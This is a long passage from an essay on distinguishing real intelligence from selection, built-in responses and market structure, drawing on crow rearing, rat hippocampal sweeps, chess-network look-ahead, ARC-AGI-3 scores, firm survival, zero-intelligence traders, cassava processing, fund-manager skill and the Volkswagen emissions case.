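Even the exclusions depend on how an observer describes the system. Suppose a device multiplies its input by a number, and raises that number whenever its last output was weak. If the number counts as part of the rule, the rule changes and the device is in Class III. If it counts as part of the device's memory, the rule "multiply by the stored number, then update it" never changes, and the device is in Class II. The paper lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although the two terms usually mean the same thing. The simulations also used only inputs and outputs, so they analyse behaviour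 more closely but don't examine the inside of the system.

### Raising crows without teachers

A system's past can be easier to investigate. Young New Caledonian crows in the wild spend months with parents that use tools, so an adult's skill with a twig might come from its genes, from copying or from its own discoveries. In 2005, Ben Kenward and colleagues reported on four crows they had raised by hand, away from adult crows. People regularly showed two of them how to get food out of crevices with twigs, while the other two never saw anyone use a tool. All four came to use twigs to get food, and one also tore a strip from a leaf to make a tool, which nobody had demonstrated.

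Four birds are enough to establish that crows can develop tool use without a model to copy, since a single untaught bird doing so would have shown it, but they are far too few to show that teaching makes no difference. The same team later reported that the birds with human teachers handled and inserted twigs more often.

It's less clear what the crows inherited. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected to the way researchers used such experiments, because an animal raised in isolation is isolated only from particular things. Kenward's crows had no teachers, but they had twigs, holes and plenty of time to practise. Young crows first rub and poke twigs against things without getting food. Selection may have given them little more than an urge to do this, and they may have learned the rest by occasionally getting food. An experimenter could separate the inborn part from the practised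 part by raising some crows with twigs but no food in holes.

The experiment also leaves open what a crow can later do with its tools. Selection presumably supplied the babbling that human babies do without lessons, but that doesn't mean it supplied the sentences they say as adults. The rearing experiment does add to the list of ready responses that a test has to avoid. Poking a twig into a new hole is now poor evidence that a crow has worked anything out, so tests have to require more, as the trap-tubes and trap-tables did.

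The case of a captive crow called Betty shows how much the list matters. In 2002 Alex Weir and colleagues reported that she bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Many people took this as an invention, since crows don't find garden wire in the forest. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows bend the plant stems they use as tools. Betty came from the wild, so she may have done something similar before.

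Suppose a crow that could work out the need for a hook would bend the wire 30% of the time. Before 2016, a researcher might have given a crow with only its usual responses a 1% chance of bending it, so Betty's hook would have been 30 times as likely if she had worked out the need for one. If bending is one of the usual responses, that chance might be 15%, and the hook is only twice as likely if she worked it out. Betty may still have understood why she needed a hook, but her success is much weaker evidence of this than it seemed.

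### Rats at a choice point

A rat that reaches a fork in a maze often stops and turns its head from one path to the other. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* traces the observation to the psychologist Robert Yerkes. A later researcher named it vicarious trial and error, on the idea that the rat was trying the paths in its head. Edward Tolman found that rats did this more while learning to tell a black curtain from a white one, and less once they knew the task well. We'd expect this if the rats were deliberating, but a rat that was merely unsure might also hesitate.

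Brain recordings can help here. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when a rat is in a particular spot. Recording enough of these cells together lets researchers estimate the rat's location from the cells alone. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, did this with rats making decisions in a maze. At the choice point, the estimated location ran ahead of the rat down one path and then the other, though the rat had taken neither. It ran ahead more than behind, so the cells weren't just repeating the route the rat had already taken. The same happened when rats were recovering from an error.

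Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that place cells in rats switched between representing two upcoming paths in a constant rhythm of about eight cycles a second. Dennett's Popperian creatures, which try out actions internally before acting, should show something like this activity. But the activity could represent both paths without helping the rat to choose. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the switching grew stronger as the rats approached the decision, but didn't appear to control directly which way they went. The signal might keep both options available to another part of the brain that makes the choice.

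Three studies published in July and August 2026 complicate the matter further. Mesa (2026), in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, reports that these sweeps of activity alternate between left and right when a rat wanders, but turn towards a goal when it has one. In one study, rats chased food on a string. The sweeps narrowed towards the food even when the rat couldn't reach it, and when a rat lost track of the food, the sweeps turned towards it before the rat did.

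In another of the studies, researchers raised some of a maze's platforms, so that the rats often couldn't move in the direction they wanted. The sweeps still pointed to the goal. If the rats used sweeps to compare the available routes, we would expect the sweeps to follow the open ones. The result fits attention to the goal better than route comparison, although an animal looking for a way round also needs to keep track of its goal. Redish, one of the two researchers behind the 2007 result, told Mesa that the current theory still treats the goal-directed sweeps as some sort of planning signal.

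Another kind of hippocampal activity, called replay, shows that a memory can easily be mistaken for a plan. When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that represents a whole path. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, concluded that the replayed paths reflected where the rat had been, not where it was about to go. Replay is a different signal from the sweeps, so this doesn't count directly against Johnson and Redish's interpretation.

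To find out whether the brain uses the sweeps, researchers need to interfere with them. One recent experiment used light to disturb the timing of place cells in running rats. Each cell still fired in its usual place, but the cells no longer fired in their usual sequences. The rats became much worse at learning trips that required them to remember which arm of the maze they had last visited. They learned about as well as other rats on trips that required only one fixed turn.

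This is better evidence that the sequences play a causal role. Yet only four rats received the effective treatment in the learning test, and the cells that the researchers stimulated also connect to other brain areas. The disturbance also affected learning over many trials, so the result doesn't show what happens in a single decision. A more direct test would be to silence only the activity that represents the left-hand path while the rat is at the fork, and record whether the rat then chooses the right-hand path more often.

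### Look-ahead in chess networks

Experimenters can interfere with an artificial neural network far more precisely than with a rat. Chess makes a good test because strong chess programs usually search, meaning they try out possible moves and replies before choosing. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play with no search program attached. They gave it positions from 10 million games, with evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional program that searches. The network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people.

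The chess network's moves alone don't show how it chose them. It may have recognised patterns that usually call for a certain move, or its layers may have calculated what would follow each move. Its training also relied on a great deal of searching that Stockfish had already done to produce the evaluations.

Erik Jenner and colleagues looked inside a similar network, from the program Leela Chess Zero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used puzzles in which the right first move depends on a later one. Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, then on a slightly different position in which the solution no longer works. The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. They copied the values for one square from the second run into the first, let the network finish, and measured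 how much less it favoured the right first move.

Copying the values made little difference for most squares, but often a large one for the square to which the player's later move would go. The researchers also trained a simple decoder to read the network's internal values. In positions where the network found a single best line, the decoder predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

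The decoder's success would be fairly weak evidence by itself. A good first move often makes the later one obvious, so the network could contain information about the later move as a by-product, without using it to choose the first. That information would be like the barometer's needle in the umbrella example. Suppose a decoder would do this well with probability 0.9 if the network used the later move to choose the first, and 0.6 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. If altering the values for the later square would change the first move with probability 0.8 when the network used them and 0.05 when it didn't, then observing a change would favour the hypothesis that the network used them by 16 to 1.

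Altering an internal state can mislead too. The copied values may put the network into a condition that never arises in play, so a worse move might reflect damage. That's why it matters that the effect was much smaller for most other squares. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret, because a second part of the network may do the same job.

Later work found more evidence of look-ahead in chess networks, but also found that look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz reported that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though the extent varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in a chess network, learned expectations about which moves are usually good (priors)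 override look-ahead, so the network may fail a puzzle even though some of its parts have looked ahead. The paper suggests that the same may be true of Ruoss and colleagues' network, which has a similar architecture, but confirming this would require examining that network's internals.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) also found planning in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They identified internal values that encoded where the agent was going to move and push boxes, and by changing those values they could make it take a longer route than it otherwise would. But Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that language models did arithmetic with many narrow rules of thumb that together usually gave the right answer, rather than with a general method. Good performance at something that people do by reasoning is therefore a poor guide to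 how a system does it.

The chess networks keep a fixed rule while they play, so Kagan and colleagues' measure would place them below Class III and not count them as agents. But Leela's network seems to predict, so a system can apparently look ahead without changing its own rule. This is another reason not to treat that measure as a test for prediction.

### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Looking inside a system can show that it predicts, but not how much its makers supplied. The AI researcher François Chollet addressed this in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a bad measure of intelligence because a developer can buy almost any amount of it with built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some refinements, the score for a task on which a system reaches a given level of skill is

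generalisation difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system met while learning.

Suppose two programs learn a new game equally well, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first had built-in knowledge of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, which gives a score of 2. The second had 0.5 and 0.7, which gives a score of 0.5. The first program is four times as intelligent on this task, although an observer watching them play would see no difference. For crows, Kenward's rearing experiment suggests roughly how much of their tool use to count as built-in knowledge.

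The measure fits the working definition of intelligence well because a ready-made response earns no credit under either. It is hard to apply, though, because Chollet defines its quantities by the length of the shortest program that could do a given job, and no general method can calculate that length. In practice, researchers try to design tasks for which people and machines start with similar knowledge.

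The latest attempt is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human standard for each level is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. The score is that number divided by the machine's number of actions, squared and capped at 1. A machine that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 therefore gets 1%, which penalises trying everything. People solved all 135 games, while every leading AI model tested at the release scored below 1%.

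Six months later, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports both scores, each the highest so far on its harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each reply.

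| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness's share of the result depends on whether we count the harness or the reasoning first. Going from no reasoning on the Standard harness to maximum reasoning on the Provider Adapter adds 63.4 points. If we count the reasoning first, it adds 27.5 points and the harness adds 35.9, but if we count the harness first, it adds 61.5 and the reasoning only 1.9. The two contributions overlap, and a score already at 96.7% has almost no room to rise.

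The Provider Adapter contains no rules or solutions for the games, so it mainly gave Astra a better memory of its own work. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had to rely on a few notes would also play badly, even if they were just as able to work out a rule. On this reading, much of Astra's shortfall on the Standard harness is a failure of performance rather than competence.

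But memory can't account for the whole result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% with the same two kinds of help, which is still far below Astra's score. The exact gain is uncertain because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold improvement, while a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold. The two figures may come from different sets of games.

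Some harnesses supply much more than memory. The Decoder describes one that people built by hand for a game they already knew. With it, the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the intelligence behind the 97.1% evidently came from the people who wrote the harness. Chollet similarly rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general features that any customer can use.

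ARC Prize found that Astra described the games as logical rules, invented a shorthand for keeping track of them, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This looks like a written world model, but the written rules might play little part in choosing the moves. Somebody could test this by altering one rule in Astra's notes and checking whether its next move changes accordingly.

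Training is the component we know least about. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's actions in the game but not any earlier practice on similar games, so it measures only part of the experience in Chollet's formula. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this doubt about Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July 2026. Its developers finished it after the games' format became public, so they could have trained it on similar puzzles.

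Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, provide some support for the suspicion. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. We would expect this pattern if Opus 5 had practised on the genre, but it doesn't prove that any practice took place.

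Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to it. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. People also benefit from past experience, since many of the first-time players had presumably grown up with video games. A fairer comparison would need a record of what each side had practised, or a kind of game new to both.

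## Firms, markets and traditions

The people who run firms, trade in markets and cook by old recipes are obviously intelligent in the working sense, but it's much less clear whether their intelligence explains how well the firm, market or recipe works. A firm may prosper because its owner understood the business, or because many firms tried different things and this one happened to try something profitable.

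### Firms that survive

Economists usually predict what firms will do by assuming that they maximise profit. Robert Hall and Charles Hitch challenged this assumption in 1939, arguing that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs rather than by the calculations that economic theory prescribes (Levallois 2008, *One Analogy Can Hide Another*).

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could keep many of their predictions without assuming that firms maximise profit. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. In his most extreme example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller knew. If the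 petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move too, without any traveller changing course.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that they haven't changed their workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Alchian concluded that such surveys can't refute the economist's prediction that higher wages reduce the use of labour, because the prediction is about the surviving firms as a group.

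He argued that surviving firms only have to do better than their actual competitors, not earn the highest possible profit, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. He also thought that real firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, rather than acting at random, and that they sometimes discover something better by copying badly.

In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that firms behave as if they maximised profit, because those that strayed far from it would be unlikely to last. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he knew the equations of motion, and to leaves, which grow as if each were trying to get the most sunlight. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read Alchian in a similar way. They say that firms can't operate as rational profit maximisers, but that market environments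 favour the firms that fit them best, which lets economists model firms as if they were.

Edith Penrose objected to Alchian's argument in 1952. She argued that firms compete because people want profits, whereas animals compete because they have more young than can survive, so a theory that leaves out what people want can't explain the competition it relies on. She added that firms try to change their environment to suit themselves. A firm might lobby for a tariff, for example, instead of leaving its survival to market selection.

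Sidney Winter asked in 1964 what would have to be true for selection to produce the result Friedman described. A successful firm must keep doing what made it successful, and either it must grow or other firms must copy it. Conditions must also stay the same long enough for the successful behaviour to spread. Suppose 1% of an industry follows a better routine and those firms grow 5% a year faster than the rest. The routine would take about 94 years to reach half the industry, and few markets stay the same that long. Copying could spread it in a few years, but somebody has to notice which firms are doing well and guess what they are doing right.

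Winter also pointed out that selection tests only what firms actually do, not what they would do in other conditions. Suppose a shop always sets its prices 40% above cost. If a 1% price rise loses it 3.5% of its sales, 40% is the markup that maximises profit. If customers become more sensitive and the same rise loses it 6%, the best markup is 20%. The as-if theory treats an owner who is trying to maximise profit as equivalent to one who inherited the 40% rule. But the first owner would cut the markup if they knew about the change, while the second might go on adding 40%.

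Long survival is weaker evidence of good management than it looks. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses their lead. By the standard formula, about 78 of the million pairs would still be playing after ten years and about 8 after a thousand, slightly fewer than Alchian says. A pair that has lasted one year has a 71% chance of lasting a second, while a pair that has lasted a hundred years has a 99.5% chance of lasting another year. The old pairs are safer because one player has usually built up a long lead, much as an old firm may have accumulated savings. Old firms could therefore fail less often than new ones without having learned anything.

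### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) ran markets in which "zero-intelligence" computer programs replaced human traders and made random bids and offers, whereas Alchian's random travellers were imaginary. The markets were double auctions, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce offers, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. In one version, a budget constraint stopped buyers from paying more than the goods were worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their costs.

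Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible gain. Suppose three buyers value an item at £10, £8 and £4, and three sellers have costs of £3, £5 and £9. The total gain is largest, at £10, when the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers. If the £10 buyer instead buys from the £9 seller, and the £8 buyer from the £3 seller, the gain is £6 and the efficiency is 60%. If the best two trades are made and the £4 buyer then buys from the £9 seller, the extra trade loses £5 and reduces the total gain to £5. The budget constraint rules out this extra trade, because at any price at least one side would lose money.

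Across five markets, the random programs with a budget constraint achieved between 97% and nearly 100% of the possible gain, while human traders achieved between 90% and 100%. Programs without the constraint did much worse, achieving only about 49% in one market.

Gode and Sunder attribute most of the efficiency to the structure of the auction, a third explanation alongside selection and intelligence. Those two do not explain the high scores, because nobody removed the unsuccessful programs and no program learned anything. A buyer who can bid up to £10 will usually outbid one who can bid only up to £4, even if both bid at random, so the rules tend to bring the right buyers and sellers together.

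The budget constraint doesn't seem to be a rule of the market. An exchange can't stop a buyer from paying more than an item is worth to her, because only she knows that value. In a real market, the constraint seems to depend on the traders' own good sense, but refusing to trade at a loss requires very little intelligence.

Gode and Sunder also reported that prices came close to the theoretical equilibrium, the price at which buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, tested this by changing the supply and demand. When the two were asymmetric, the random traders' average prices could be far from equilibrium, and Cliff and Bruten could predict how far with a probability calculation. They concluded that the price result was an artefact of the markets Gode and Sunder had chosen.

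Suppose, for example, that ten sellers would each accept as little as £50, and five buyers would each pay up to £150. Sellers who want to sell will undercut one another until the price is close to £50, but sellers who set prices at random have no tendency to do so. If one random bid between £0 and £150 meets one random offer between £50 and £200, and the two split the difference whenever the bid is at least as high as the offer, the average price will be £100. Efficiency will still be 100% once all five buyers have bought, because every sale produces a gain of £100 whatever the price.

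Changing the supply and demand was therefore a perturbation test, and it showed that the rules of the auction aren't enough to explain why prices settle where they do among human traders, though they may explain why the goods reach the right people. Cliff and Bruten then gave the programs a simple form of learning that adjusted their profit margins in response to the market. These traders came significantly closer to the human results. Prices could therefore settle through trial and error, without any trader having a model of the market.

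Random trading can also explain some features of real markets. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, compared a model of random orders with data from the London Stock Exchange. Across 11 stocks, the model accounted for 96% of the variation in the average gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 76% of the variation in how quickly prices drifted. However, the model's order rates come from the data, and traders may put plenty of thought into placing those orders.

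In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used machine learning to find strategies that beat a market of simple zero-intelligence traders. If traders copied whatever made money, such a market would not stay simple for long. Intelligence therefore still affects who gets the gains from trade, even though the auction's rules may largely determine their total.

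### A wheel that improved

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a device over several generations without understanding it any better. They gave French university students a four-spoked wheel with a weight on each spoke that could be set at any of 12 positions. The students had to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, while placing the centre of mass high and towards the front gives it a better start, so the best setting is a compromise.

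There were 14 chains of five students. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two settings and speeds. The average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, and the maximum was about 154. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which would be faster. The average score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

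In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory. This didn't make the wheels improve any faster. Many students inherited a theory about only one of the two factors, which led them to try a narrower range of wheels. They understood that factor better than students without a theory did, but they understood the other factor less well.

The psychologist François Osiurak and his team argue in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that the test of understanding was faulty. Students could answer "no difference" for each pair, but that answer was always wrong. They might have expected the three possible answers to be correct about equally often, and so chosen "no difference" about a third of the time. A student who would score 7 out of 10 without that option would then average about 4.7, which is close to what Derex and colleagues found.

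This could explain the low scores, but it doesn't fully explain why they failed to rise. An improvement in understanding that would have raised scores from 5 to 7 without the extra option should still have raised them from 3.3 to 4.7 with it. Derex and colleagues' statistical estimates don't rule out a rise of about one question over the whole chain, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but probably not a large one.

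Osiurak's team built their own wheel, wrote longer tests without the "no difference" option, and added a group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose as the wheels improved. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, then ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. Speeds rose again, and scores on the ten pairs rose slightly. Participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs weren't associated with either the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels.

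Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because people had practised building wheels but then had to compare them. Their own measure also has a weakness, because it gives credit for saying that the weights should be near the hub, which someone who had inherited a fast wheel could learn just by looking at it. A better test would be to change the track or the wheel and see whether later generations adjust their settings more sensibly on the first attempt.

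The two sides disagree less than it may seem. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd say they never denied that reasoning plays a part, and claimed only that technology can improve without people understanding it better. Olivier Morin, who wasn't involved in the experiment, told Scientific American in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that the students didn't tinker at random. Even the first students avoided many useless settings, so the chains combined selection with some sensible guesses.

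In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes criticises Osiurak's side for not showing that reasoning about tools is a special kind of reasoning, and the side that credits copying for not saying what goes on in the mind of a person who copies. She also warns that people in modern Western societies may think about tools differently from people elsewhere and from our Stone Age ancestors.

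### Bitter cassava

Bitter cassava is a South American root crop that releases cyanide when cut or chewed. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made its preparation the best-known field case of a recipe that works better than its users understand. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for about two more days before baking them.

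Henrich argues that a cook who relied on her own experience would drop some of these steps. Boiling the roots would remove most of the bitterness and prevent immediate illness, so the other steps would seem pointless. The remaining cyanide causes harm over years, and by then she would have little reason to blame the recipe. In this case, intelligent experimentation could make things worse, and people would do better to copy their mothers exactly.

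Others have found that growers know a good deal about the poison. Warren Wilson and Darna Dufour reported in 2002 that the Tukanoans they worked with distinguish bitter from sweet varieties and grow mostly the bitter ones, which yielded more. In Malawi, Linley Chiwona-Karltun and colleagues found that farmers' judgements of bitterness matched the measured levels of the compounds that produce cyanide. Women there also valued bitter varieties because thieves and animals tended to leave them alone. These growers know that the root is dangerous unless it is processed.

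But Henrich's argument allows for cooks knowing that the whole procedure removes the poison. They may still not know what each step contributes, or that a root can be harmful after it stops tasting bitter. Researchers could test this by describing two shortened recipes to experienced cooks, one missing a step that removes cyanide and the other missing a step that doesn't, and asking which they would use to feed their children.

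Zaire had something close to a natural experiment. In the early 1990s, researchers including Hans Rosling reported that a new road had made it profitable to sell cassava in the capital, and that some villagers had cut the soaking time from about three days to one. Konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs associated with cyanide from cassava, appeared in the area. We would expect people to shorten the soaking if they didn't know that the later days mattered. But people who needed the money or food might have knowingly taken the risk, so the episode is only moderate evidence that they didn't know.

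The evidence for selection is also thinner than Henrich's account might suggest. Nobody recorded which earlier recipes the Tukanoans tried or why some disappeared. Harm that takes years to appear is hard for selection to act on too, unless people tend to copy the healthiest families or poorly fed communities shrink. Careful cooks may have worked out some of the steps, for example by noticing what happened to animals that drank the liquid, and their descendants may have kept the steps but forgotten the reasons.

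### Fund managers

Fund managers can see their results every day, unlike cooks, who may wait years to learn that something is wrong. Even so, it's difficult to tell whether a successful manager is skilled or lucky, because any large group of forecasters produces some lucky survivors. In 2010, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French tried to distinguish skill from luck using American share funds from 1984 to 2006.

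They measured each fund's alpha, which is its average return beyond what a passive portfolio with similar risks would have earned. Then they subtracted that alpha from the fund's return in every month, leaving the same ups and downs but no skill. They created 10,000 alternative histories for all the funds by drawing months at random, with repeats allowed. The simulations showed how good the best funds would look if nobody had any skill.

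After costs, the real funds mostly did worse than the simulated ones, and very few managers seemed skilled enough to earn back their fees. Before costs, the best funds did better than luck would explain and the worst did worse. The results were consistent with true alphas with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year.

A difference of that size is almost impossible to detect in one manager's record. Suppose a manager really beats the comparison portfolio by 1.25 points a year on average, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. It would take 64 years, longer than most managers' careers, for the average to be two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

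Later research suggests that Fama and French's method may miss real skill. Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu showed in 2022 that the method's random draws can leave funds with short histories very few months of data, which produces extreme results by chance. The best simulated funds then look too good, and real funds look unremarkable in comparison. Harvey and Liu also found that a rival method, published in 2006, often detects skill where there is none.

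Investors' behaviour can hide skill as well. If a fund manager does well, investors give her more money, and a large fund is harder to invest profitably than a small one, so her returns may fall to the average even though she is as skilled as before. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen therefore multiplied each fund's extra return before fees by the amount it managed. In 2015 they reported that, by this measure, the average fund added about $3.2 million a year and differences between managers lasted as long as ten years. An ordinary return after fees is poor evidence that a manager has no skill, although an investor may still have no reason to pay her.

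### Systems that harm people efficiently

Efficient harm, like the perfect honeycomb, could come from either a plan or a process of selection. People often conclude that somebody must have designed a system to harm them because it does so efficiently. *Optimisation* gave the example of people who think the system exists to keep them from owning a house.

A company might make customers click through five confusing pages to cancel a subscription because a manager planned to wear them down. The same pages could also result from software that showed different versions to different customers and kept whichever led to the fewest cancellations. In that case, nobody needed to know why the five pages worked, and the staff may believe they had chosen the version customers liked best.

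The company's response to exposure provides some evidence of whether the problem was planned. If a newspaper reports it, people who didn't know about it may be surprised and fix it, while people who planned it are more likely to deny or hide it. But a company may also defend a profitable practice that nobody planned. Concealment is more informative if it began before anyone complained, because the people involved must already have known there was something to hide.

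Internal records are usually better evidence. Suppose investigators who can search the company's emails would find one clearly stating a plan 60% of the time if there was a plan, and an equally damning one only 2% of the time if there wasn't. Finding such an email would favour a plan by 30 to 1, while finding none would favour no plan by only about 2.5 to 1 (0.98 to 0.40). If nobody outside the company can search its records, the lack of a damning email is not evidence against a plan.

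A third kind of evidence is what happens after somebody blocks the method. Suppose a regulator bans the five pages. If selection produced them, cancellations should rise sharply and then fall slowly as the software tries new versions. If a manager wanted to prevent cancellations, the company might introduce a different obstacle on the day of the ban, such as requiring customers to telephone. Software can test many pages in a week, so a fast replacement alone doesn't show intent. A replacement chosen before the company had any results to learn from is much stronger evidence.

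Volkswagen's diesel cars provided all three kinds of evidence. In 2014 American researchers reported that some of them emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. Engineers could have caused this without planning to deceive anyone, by keeping whatever settings passed the test. Volkswagen told regulators that the causes were technical and recalled cars for a software update, but emissions stayed too high. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected official tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Investigators later found internal records of the scheme. They also established that engineers had used the recall to improve the detection, by having the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, which is very hard to explain without an intent to deceive.

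People who have learned to distrust conspiracy theories may dismiss cases like this too quickly. The opposite mistake, which *Optimisation* also mentions, is to assume that a bad outcome won't happen because nobody wants it. The best protection against both mistakes is to set the prior odds by the kind of case. A secret plan is more plausible if a few people could carry it out and profit from it than if thousands would have to cooperate silently. For instance, identical prices at two petrol stations might come from an agreement or from one owner copying the other's sign, and two owners could easily keep an agreement secret.

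Intent can also enter at different stages. One reader of *Optimisation* described an art contest in which an art lover predicts that a contest will find good art, the contest selects it, and the artists try to predict what will win. A manager who tells the software to minimise cancellations intends that goal, but she may not imagine the five pages that result. If she later learns why the pages work and keeps them anyway, the harm to customers is deliberate from then on, even though nobody designed it.

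## The objection that selection is itself a kind of intelligence

If software shows customers different cancellation pages and keeps the ones that work, we could say either that it selects pages or that it learns about customers. Some biologists and computer scientists think natural selection can also be described as learning. If they are right, it may be a mistake to ask whether selection or intelligence explains a pattern, because selection would be one kind of intelligence.

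The working definition of intelligence makes this objection harder to dismiss. A rat that discovers by trial and error that a lever brings food counts as intelligent, even if it predicts nothing, because nobody supplied that way of getting food. When a new drug kills most of a population of bacteria and a resistant strain takes over, nobody supplied the population's way of surviving either. If trial and error counts as intelligence in the rat, it isn't obvious why it shouldn't in the bacteria.

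### Fitness and likelihood

Selection and reasoning from evidence can even follow the same equation. Suppose half of a population is type A and half is type B, and each A leaves three offspring while each B leaves one. Three of every four offspring are then A's, so the share of A's has risen from 50% to 75%:

(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

Now suppose a doctor thinks two diagnoses are equally probable. A test gives a result that has probability 0.6 under the first diagnosis and 0.2 under the second. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the first diagnosis becomes

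(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The answers match because only the ratio of 3 to 1 matters. A type's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness corresponds to the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Another generation would raise the share of A's to 90%, and a second independent result of the same strength would raise the doctor's confidence to 90%. A mutation with a 3% advantage is like a hypothesis favoured by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 in each generation, so it takes hundreds of generations to spread.

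Marc Harper and Cosma Shalizi independently pointed out this identity in 2009, Harper in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* and Shalizi in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) goes further and proposes that fitness is a likelihood. On this view, each type carries a model of its environment, and selection favours the types whose models predict it best. For example, a plant whose seeds nearly all sprout in March in effect carries a model that gives a mild spring a high probability.

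But processes can share an equation without sharing a mechanism. If two savings accounts each hold £100 and one of them triples, its share of the money rises from 50% to 75% by the same arithmetic as a Bayesian update, though neither account has inferred anything. Shalizi claims only that Bayesian updating follows the equation for selection, not that selection is a form of Bayesian reasoning. Harper also treats Bayesian inference as the special case, because a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, whereas the probability of a test result under one diagnosis doesn't depend on how probable the doctor thinks the other diagnosis is.

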